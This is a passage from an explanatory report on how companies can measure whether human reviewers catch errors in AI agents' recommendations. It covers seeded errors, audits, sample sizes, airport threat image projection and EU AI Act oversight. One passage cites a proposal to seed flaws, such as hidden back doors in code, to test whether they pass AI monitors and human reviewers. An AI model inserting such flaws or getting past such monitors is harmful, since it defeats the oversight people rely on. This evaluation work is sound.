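Zara then changed the tool's screen twice. In the summer of 2011, it added managers' clearance revenue as a percentage of what the stock would have earned at full price, which had no detectable effect on how often they followed the recommendations. In the summer of 2012, it added each manager's own figure from the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers then followed the recommendations about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to managers in countries where Zara owned the stores.

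Zara made these changes everywhere at once, so the result is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The biggest increase (15.3 points) came from franchise managers who had followed the tool least, while those who had followed it most began following it less often. Some of this could be chance, because people with an unusually high or low rate in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next.

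Even so, one extra number on the screen seems to have lowered the correction rate by several points. A company that saw such a drop might wrongly conclude that its algorithm had improved. Zara's revenue figures also rose between 2010 and 2013, but other things may have changed over those years.

Workload could raise or lower the correction rate. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional price that managers had to set within a product group made them 2.6 percentage points more likely to change a recommendation. It made franchise managers 1.5 points less likely to do so. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers handed the harder problems to the tool. The other managers worked together at Zara's headquarters and may have felt they had to prove themselves to their colleagues.

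The records show Zara's correction rate but not its catch rate, false correction rate or agent error rate. The researchers assume that the tool's prices would maximise revenue. The pilot supports this on average, but a manager who cut a price because a competitor across the street had done so might have been right.

The results from Zara and Tapestry suggest that the effect of explaining a system depends on which part a company explains. Tapestry's allocators could see how the algorithm calculated a number, so they could dispute the steps. Zara's managers learned what the prices were meant to achieve and how well they were doing, which gave them a reason to abandon the old rule. At Zalando, managers said in interviews that they distrusted the algorithm partly because they couldn't see how it worked. Showing them the calculation might reduce their overrides, or it might encourage the kind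 of troubleshooting that occurred at Tapestry.

### When the recommendation is right but awkward

A worker may also change a recommendation because it's hard to carry out. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines warehouse workers at the Chinese company Alibaba, where an algorithm selects a box for each order and gives instructions for packing it. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages.

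Some packers who overruled the algorithm had information it lacked. For example, a packer holding a coat can feel how tightly it will fold. Others wanted to avoid a complicated job. An algorithm may find a way to fit six items into a small box that requires placing each one exactly right, and a packer may use a larger box instead.

Sun and colleagues built a new version of the algorithm that predicted which packages packers would move to a larger box and adjusted its instructions for them in advance. In a randomised trial, the share of these packages that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite an earlier version of this work as one of several cases in which designers improved an algorithm after learning why people departed from it.

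A correction rate doesn't show whether a packer had a better idea or was avoiding a fiddly job. A company that counts every correction as an error by the algorithm will overestimate how often the algorithm is wrong, while a company that dismisses them all as laziness will lose the packers' knowledge.

### Does experience help?

Experienced employees should be better at recognising a wrong recommendation, but they may also be more reluctant to accept a right one. *Algorithm Augmented Work*, which studied corporate IT support workers, predicts that people with an intermediate amount of experience will work best with an algorithm. It argues that each additional year on the job teaches a worker less than the year before, while experts are more prone to algorithm aversion.

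Suppose that three engineers each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and that overruling a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision.

| | Wrong ones overruled | Right ones overruled | Correction rate | Change in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New engineer | 20 | 18 | 3.8% | +2 |
| Some experience | 60 | 36 | 9.6% | +24 |
| Veteran | 70 | 108 | 17.8% | −38 |

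The veteran has the highest catch rate but still does the most damage, because there are nine times as many right recommendations as wrong ones. She might, however, be the best reviewer for a new machine, on which the agent makes many more mistakes. If 300 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong and she reviewed them in the same way, she would catch 210 errors and spoil 84 right recommendations, a net gain of 126 right decisions. The engineer with some experience would add 152. At an error rate of 50%, the veteran would add 290 right decisions and the engineer with some experience would add 280.

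### Raising a forecast and lowering it

Demand planners often adjust a computer's forecast of how much customers will buy. Their adjustments are unusually easy to judge, because anyone can later compare actual sales with both the original forecast and the planner's version.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets) combined data on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically made forecasts more accurate and less biased for just over half of the products, although results varied between datasets. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, particularly when the reduction was large.

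A company could use this pattern to decide which adjustments to review. It should also measure the size of the gains and losses, since improving just over half of the forecasts could still increase the total error. For example, a planner who improves six forecasts by 5 units each and worsens four by 20 units each removes 30 units of error and adds 80.

Forecasts also show that it can be hard to call a recommendation right or wrong. Almost every forecast misses by some amount, so the catch rate depends on how big a miss the company counts as an error. Suppose the system forecasts 110 sales, the planner changes this to 104, and customers buy 100. If only a miss of more than 20 counts as an error, her change counts as a needless correction of a right recommendation, even though her forecast was closer.

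Once the company had set that threshold, it could score the forecasts its planners left alone in the same way. It would then have all three rates without asking anyone to do extra checks.

### Whose interests the correction serves

A reviewer's manager or customer may want a particular answer, whether or not the recommendation is right. At the car-parts retailer described in FM magazine, managers chose parts for both company-owned and independent stores. They were equally likely to override the model for both kinds of store, but the overrides were very different.

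| | Overrides that reduced stock | Overrides that increased stock |
|---|---|---|
| Company-owned stores | 7% | 93% |
| Independent stores | 37% | 63% |

The owners of independent stores worried more about cash and tended to see the model as a way to sell them more parts. Managers often gave in and left out products that would probably have sold. These reductions made the stocking decisions worse, whereas planners in the data that Fildes and colleagues analysed usually did well when they lowered a forecast. Direction alone is therefore not enough to judge a correction, because a planner who has noticed falling demand and a manager trying to please a store owner may both choose a lower number.

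BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes a similar conflict, summarising a 2026 report by Business Insider. Amazon introduced an AI system that recommends how many people should work in each part of a warehouse. Managers repeatedly overrode it and found loopholes to add staff hours. Some asked their superiors to switch off its controls.

Several of the managers' reasons sound justified. They said the system moved workers away from areas that urgently needed them and didn't account for individual employees' strengths and weaknesses. A manager who knows that two of tomorrow's five packers are new has information that could change the right answer.

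But managers also feared that having too few people would hurt their own area's productivity. A manager responsible for a single area has reason to keep an extra worker even when another area needs that worker more. Amazon can't tell from the override alone whether the manager knew something relevant or was protecting a productivity target.

The account gives no override rate and doesn't compare the managers' staffing with the system's. Amazon told reporters that the account reflected the limited experiences of a few managers. The company reportedly concluded that the system couldn't deliver its expected benefits unless people followed its advice, and plans stricter controls to reduce overrides. Those controls would lower the correction rate whether or not the managers had been right. Amazon could learn more by following the system's recommendation on a random selection of shifts and the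 manager's on the rest, then comparing how much work the whole warehouse completed. Where a bad recommendation could endanger someone, Amazon would need to let managers step in.

### Merging and undoing code

Software teams have a similar record of acceptance. A reviewer can merge a proposed change into the program's main version or ask for something different. The share of proposed changes that reviewers merge is an acceptance rate. If a merged change causes trouble later, the team can revert it, which restores the earlier code and counts as a late correction.

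In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues reported that output doubled while merge and revert rates stayed flat. We might have expected the merge rate to rise if reviewers had stopped rejecting bad code to keep up, and the revert rate to rise if many more of the merged changes had been faulty.

However, a flat rate still means more errors in total when there is twice as much code. Suppose a team proposes 1,000 changes, merges 800 and later reverts 16 of them. If reverts catch one in four of the faulty changes that were merged, then 64 faulty changes got through review and 48 remain in the program. If the team doubles its output at the same rates, 96 remain.

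The merge rate can also stay flat while review gets worse. Suppose 20% of proposed changes are faulty, and reviewers reject 80% of those and 5% of the good ones. They reject 20% of all changes, and the faulty changes they merge make up 4% of all proposals. Later, 27% of proposed changes are faulty, and hurried reviewers reject only 60% of those and still 5% of the good ones. They still reject about 20% of all changes, but the faulty changes they merge now make up almost 11% of all proposals.

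Reverts would probably rise in that case, so the flat revert rate is more reassuring than the merge rate alone. But a team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. Developers may instead correct the fault with another change, which appears in the log as new output. If they are reviewing twice as much code, they may also have less time to find faults they have already merged.

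## How can a company measure whether its reviewers catch the agent's errors?

A wrongly accepted recommendation may never be discovered, so to measure its engineers' catch rate, a company has to check some accepted recommendations itself, or plant some errors and count how many the engineers catch. A good trial does both, because planted errors may be unrealistic and real ones are slow to find.

### Deciding what counts as wrong

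Before the trial starts, the company should write down what makes a recommendation wrong and who decides. For the pump, advice to replace the bearing could count as wrong if a fitter measures the bearing's wear and finds it within the manufacturer's limit. The fitter shouldn't know whether the engineer accepted the advice, because he might lean towards her view. He also has to inspect the sensor mount before he removes the sensor.

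Reviewers can also test a recommendation by ignoring it and waiting to see whether the predicted failure happens. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a plant operator who ignores an alert to replace a pump because she has a spare ready and wants to learn whether the prediction is reliable. This works only if a failure would do little harm and the agent predicts roughly when it will happen. The log entry is also misleading, because it records a rejection even though the operator may think the alert is right.

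Even a careful judge makes a few mistakes, which can distort the result. Reviewer A accepted 873 right recommendations and 60 wrong ones. If the fitter misjudged 2% of the right ones, he would report about 17 errors that didn't exist, and 8.3% of A's accepted recommendations would appear wrong instead of 6.4%. The company could have two people judge some of the same cases separately to see how often they disagree.

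### Recording the engineer's own diagnosis

A company can have the engineer write down her own diagnosis before she sees the agent's, for a random sample of recommendations, perhaps one in 20. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this kind of independent judgement to prevent rubber-stamping. The company can then see whether she changed her diagnosis after seeing the agent's, and whether the change improved it.

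Reviewers take longer when they diagnose the problem themselves before seeing the agent's recommendation, so the company should ask them to do this for only a small sample. But a sample of one in 20 from 1,000 recommendations contains only 50, and an agent with a 10% error rate would be wrong about roughly five of them, which is too few to measure the catch rate reliably. The company should therefore include some planted errors in the sample. It can also compare the catch rates with and without a prior diagnosis to find out whether the diagnosis is worth the extra time.

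### Showing the explanation at random

The software then randomly shows or hides the explanation for each recommendation. The recommendation stays the same either way, as the quality scores did at Siemens. Where hiding the explanation could be dangerous, the software can record the engineer's first decision and then show her the explanation before she confirms.

If an engineer sees explanations for only some of the agent's recommendations, the company can compare how often she catches errors with and without them. However, what she learns about the agent from the explanations may also help her when she reviews without them, which would make the explanations look less useful than they are. The company could avoid this by giving explanations to some engineers and not to others, but it would then need many more engineers for the comparison.

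### Auditing accepted recommendations

Next, the company has the fitter check a random sample of accepted recommendations. To avoid verification bias, it should also have the fitter check a random sample of corrected ones, and weight each group by its true size.

Planted errors can't replace an audit, because an audit finds real errors that engineers missed. But audits are slow. Most of the recommendations engineers accept are right, so the fitter will spend most of his time confirming correct diagnoses, such as worn bearings.

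### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a recommendation that the company knows is wrong and places among the real ones. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) uses an example from organic chemistry to describe a careful way to make one. Someone establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and introduces a single known change.

For the pump, the company could take an old case in which a sensor had come loose and change the recommendation from "tighten the sensor" to "replace the bearing". The log would still record that painters had removed the sensor, so an engineer who checked the log could find the mistake. If she had no way to find the mistake, missing it would not show how well she checks.

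Archived cases suit decisions that engineers make from the screen. If an old case involved a loose sensor, an engineer who walks to the pump during the test will find the sensor firmly in place. To test inspections at the pump as well, the company could loosen a sensor on a standby pump and let the agent misread it.

If the engineer accepts a seeded error, the software has to stop the work order before it reaches the fitter or the parts store. It should then show her the real recommendation for the pump, in case the seeded one hid a fault.

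Some companies also run an automatic checker between the agent and the engineer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of seeded flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. A company should also record whether the checker or an engineer caught each flaw. Suppose the checker catches 80 of 100 seeded flaws and the engineers catch five of the other 20. The whole process catches 85%, but the engineers catch only 25% of the flaws that reach them.

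### Asking for the reason and the faulty step

After some of her decisions, the engineer answers two short questions about why the agent made its recommendation and which step, if any, was wrong. She should answer them for both right and wrong recommendations, and for both those she accepted and those she rejected, so that she can't tell from being asked whether a recommendation was wrong.

When a company seeds the errors itself, it can easily score the answers because it knows what it changed. *Known Good, Known Bad* asks people to locate a mistake by quoting evidence and recalculating figures, which makes guessing harder. An engineer who quotes the line about the painters has found the problem, while writing that "the diagnosis looks doubtful" could be a lucky guess.

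The company can also ask the engineer what she checked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose a particular fault. In the pump example, an engineer might confirm that the vibration data are complete and up to date, but the data would pass that check even if the sensor were loose.

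### How many cases the company needs

Reviewer A catches 40% of errors and reviewer B catches 10%, so 6.4% of the recommendations A accepts are wrong, compared with 9.6% for B. A company could use either measure to tell the two reviewers apart.

The usual formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of cases needed from each reviewer:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

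The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so the company would wrongly report a difference between two equally good reviewers one time in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the company would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

For the audit:

n = 7.84 × (0.064 × 0.936 + 0.096 × 0.904) / 0.032² ≈ 1,120

For seeded errors:

n = 7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.3² ≈ 29

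The company would therefore need to audit about 1,100 accepted recommendations from each engineer, or plant about 30 errors for each. A stricter test designed for small samples would need closer to 40 planted errors, still far fewer than an audit requires. Planting errors takes fewer cases because each one tests whether the engineer catches an error, while more than nine in ten audited cases are correct recommendations that she rightly accepted.

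If each check takes the fitter an hour, auditing both engineers would take about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work. If he checked only one in ten accepted recommendations, each engineer would have to review almost 12,000 recommendations to give him a large enough sample. It therefore makes more sense to compare individuals using seeded errors, and to use a smaller audit to estimate how many errors get past the whole team.

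### When one engineer supplies many cases

These calculations compare two particular people. A company that wants to know whether explanations help its engineers in general has to allow for the fact that ten decisions by one engineer carry less information than one decision each by ten engineers. The correction multiplies the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per engineer, and ρ (rho) measures how much more alike one engineer's results are than results from different engineers. If everyone had the same catch rate, ρ would be 0 and the company would need no correction. If half the engineers were like A and half like B, ρ would be 0.12.

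Suppose engineers catch 25% of seeded errors without explanations, and the company wants to detect a rise to 40%. The formula for two proportions gives about 149 seeded errors per group. With ten errors per engineer and ρ = 0.12, the correction factor is 1 + 9 × 0.12 = 2.08, so each group needs about 310 errors and 31 engineers. With 30 errors per engineer, each group would still need about 22 engineers, and no number of errors per engineer could reduce that below 18.

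Few plants have that many engineers. A smaller trial can still be worthwhile if it compares each engineer's results with and without explanations, because this removes the effect of lasting differences between engineers.

The errors can cause a similar problem if all the engineers judge the same few, as they did at Siemens. So a company should seed many different errors and vary which ones each engineer sees.

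### Fake weapons in real luggage

For years, airports have used a technology called threat image projection to insert false cases into security screeners' ordinary work. It adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if he suspects a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, he examines the bag again without the added image.

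In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to measure one screener's performance well. To find out, they measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck.

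A reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression, required 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Scores that affect someone's job should have a reliability of at least 0.8, which required between 159 and 324 images per screener. The required number of images grew as screeners improved, because their scores differ less once most of them catch about 90% of the images.

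These figures are much higher than the 30 seeded errors that separate A from B because the screeners differed much less from one another. The airport's results imply that ρ was only about 0.01 to 0.025. With ρ at 0.02, 30 seeded errors would give a reliability of about 0.38, compared with 0.80 for a team split between engineers like A and B. A company can't know in advance whether its reviewers differ as little as the screeners or as much as A and B, so it shouldn't send anyone for retraining based on 30 errors.

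Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who did better on the fake images also did better on the real items, so the fake images are useful for comparing screeners. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the fake ones. A plant could likewise use seeded errors to compare its engineers, but it might overestimate how many real errors they catch.

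### Errors that are too easy to spot

Unrealistic images may explain some of the gap at the airport. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners found about a third of the images at an international airport unrealistic. The system inserted a stored image of a weapon at a random spot in the image of a bag, which can leave visible flaws. Screeners may also have come to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year.

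A seeded recommendation can have similar flaws. It may use an old date format, mention a fitter who has left, or arrive at the same time every Tuesday. To test for this, the company could ask an engineer outside the trial to sort seeded recommendations from real ones. If she can pick out the seeded ones without studying the diagnosis, the engineers in the trial can too.

The kind of test mistake matters as much as how it looks. A recommendation to replace the bearing in a pump that has none would be easy to catch, so catching it would reveal little about whether engineers notice the plausible, nearly correct recommendations that real agents make. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large collection of items that represent what screeners need to find. A plant's best source is its own audit, because an engineer has already missed each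 of the errors in it at least once.

Screeners also knew that the airport was monitoring them. An engineer who knows about the seeding may check more carefully during the trial than she will afterwards, or relax once she thinks she has found this week's seeded error. Buser and colleagues note that a screener may similarly assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no fake item, so they recommend keeping covert tests as well. Few companies could keep a seeding programme secret for long, but a company can avoid announcing its timing and occasionally stage a physical fault.

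### Errors that are too frequent

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one in 100 did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People needed more evidence before they reported a rare target, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless item did not clearly change. If an engineer behaved this way, her catch rate and false correction rate would both fall as the agent improved and its errors became rarer, even if she knew as much about pumps as before.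 The size of the effect is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

Seeding has the opposite effect, because it makes errors more common. Adding 30 seeded errors to 1,000 recommendations raises the share that are wrong from 10% to 12.6%, which an engineer might not notice. But if the agent is wrong only 1% of the time, the same 30 errors raise the share to 3.9%, almost four times what she normally sees. She might then catch a larger share of errors in the trial than in ordinary work.

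Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested a much larger increase. Volunteers looked for letters or simulated tumours that appeared in 4% of images. In one condition, the researchers raised the overall share to 44% by adding images with known targets, and they told the volunteers why. The volunteers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with targets from those without did not convincingly improve. The comparison condition used two people per image, so the added targets may not explain the whole difference.

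In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a T or an O among similar shapes, and scattered extra images with known targets among the ordinary ones. The students found more of the targets in the ordinary images without raising more false alarms. But when all the extra images contained the same letter, the students improved only at finding that letter.

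If engineers respond in the same way, a plant that seeds only loose sensors will train its engineers to find loose sensors. They will catch more of the seeded errors but may miss others, such as a wrong part number, as often as before. To check for this, the company could hold back one kind of seeded error until the end of the trial and see whether engineers catch it as often as the others.

The timing of feedback can also change the result. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues' students received feedback only on the extra images, each of which contained a target. A company measuring its reviewers should probably wait until the end of the trial to tell engineers which errors it planted, except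 where it has to stop a work order. After the trial, immediate feedback on planted errors may help keep them alert.

Most of this research is about searching pictures, and diagnosing a pump takes more reasoning. The effect plausibly runs in the same direction for engineers, but a company should measure its size among its own reviewers instead of using a figure from an airport.

### Reading the results together

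The table shows how an engineer's catch rate and her answers about the agent's reasoning fit together.

| | She explains the agent's reasoning well | She explains it poorly |
|---|---|---|
| She catches most errors | She can probably spot where its reasoning fails | She probably checks the pump or the logs herself |
| She misses most errors | She may lack time, or evidence from outside the explanation | She may be approving recommendations without checking |

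An engineer with a high catch rate and poor understanding may be an excellent reviewer. If she checks every sensor in person, she doesn't need to know how the agent calculates a trend. The company should first look at her false correction rate, because someone who rejects almost everything also catches almost every error. If that rate is low, the main risk is that she will lose access to the evidence she depends on, for example if the company moves her to a control room 50 kilometres away.

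An engineer may understand the agent's reasoning but miss its errors, like the people in the apartment-price experiment who could predict a formula's output but still missed its large mistakes. A better explanation is unlikely to help her, since she already understands the reasoning. She might need a prompt to check the sensor mount, or fewer recommendations per shift.

To help separate these causes, *Known Good, Known Bad* suggests having people review some cases under neutral instructions and others after an explicit request to look for errors. If an engineer catches 40% of seeded errors in ordinary work and 85% when asked to look for them, she has the skill but isn't using it. If she catches only 45% when asked, she probably lacks knowledge or evidence.

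The company can also use the audit to check the seeded errors. Suppose an engineer catches 80% of the seeded errors but, according to the audit, about 40% of real ones. The seeded errors were then too easy or made her more careful. The company should use the audit to estimate how many errors get through, and replace the seeded errors before the next trial.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply such a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it do several things, as appropriate and proportionate. A company could use results from the trial as evidence that they can do most of these things, although the Act doesn't prescribe these tests.

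| What overseers must be able to do | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits | Predictions of which recommendations will be wrong |
| Detect and address anomalies | Catch rate, and whether the engineer's fix was right |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Diagnoses from before and after seeing the advice |
| Interpret the output correctly | Answers about the agent's reason and its faulty step |
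| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Whether a rejection actually stops the work order |
| Interrupt the system safely | A stop-button drill |

Article 14 of the AI Act sets no minimum catch rate. It calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but an engineer can know about the bias and still accept a wrong diagnosis. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for reducing this bias as unevenly divided between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that a company using a high-risk system must still ensure that the people overseeing it are competent.

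*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible compliance tests, ranging from simple checklists to costly trials of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the screen has a reject button, but the company needs a trial to find out whether engineers press it when they should. Official technical standards could eventually settle how much testing is enough. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, when European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) was updated, and it covers quality management.

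The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure and workforce management. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices.

According to a memorandum from the Northern Ireland Assembly, the EU will now regulate AI in machines separately, through its Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add the relevant safety requirements to that regulation by 2 August 2028.

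The pump agent's legal status would therefore depend on what the pump does and whether the agent is part of its safety equipment. Having an engineer approve every recommendation wouldn't be enough to determine that status. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement in a decision doesn't by itself keep a system out of the high-risk category.
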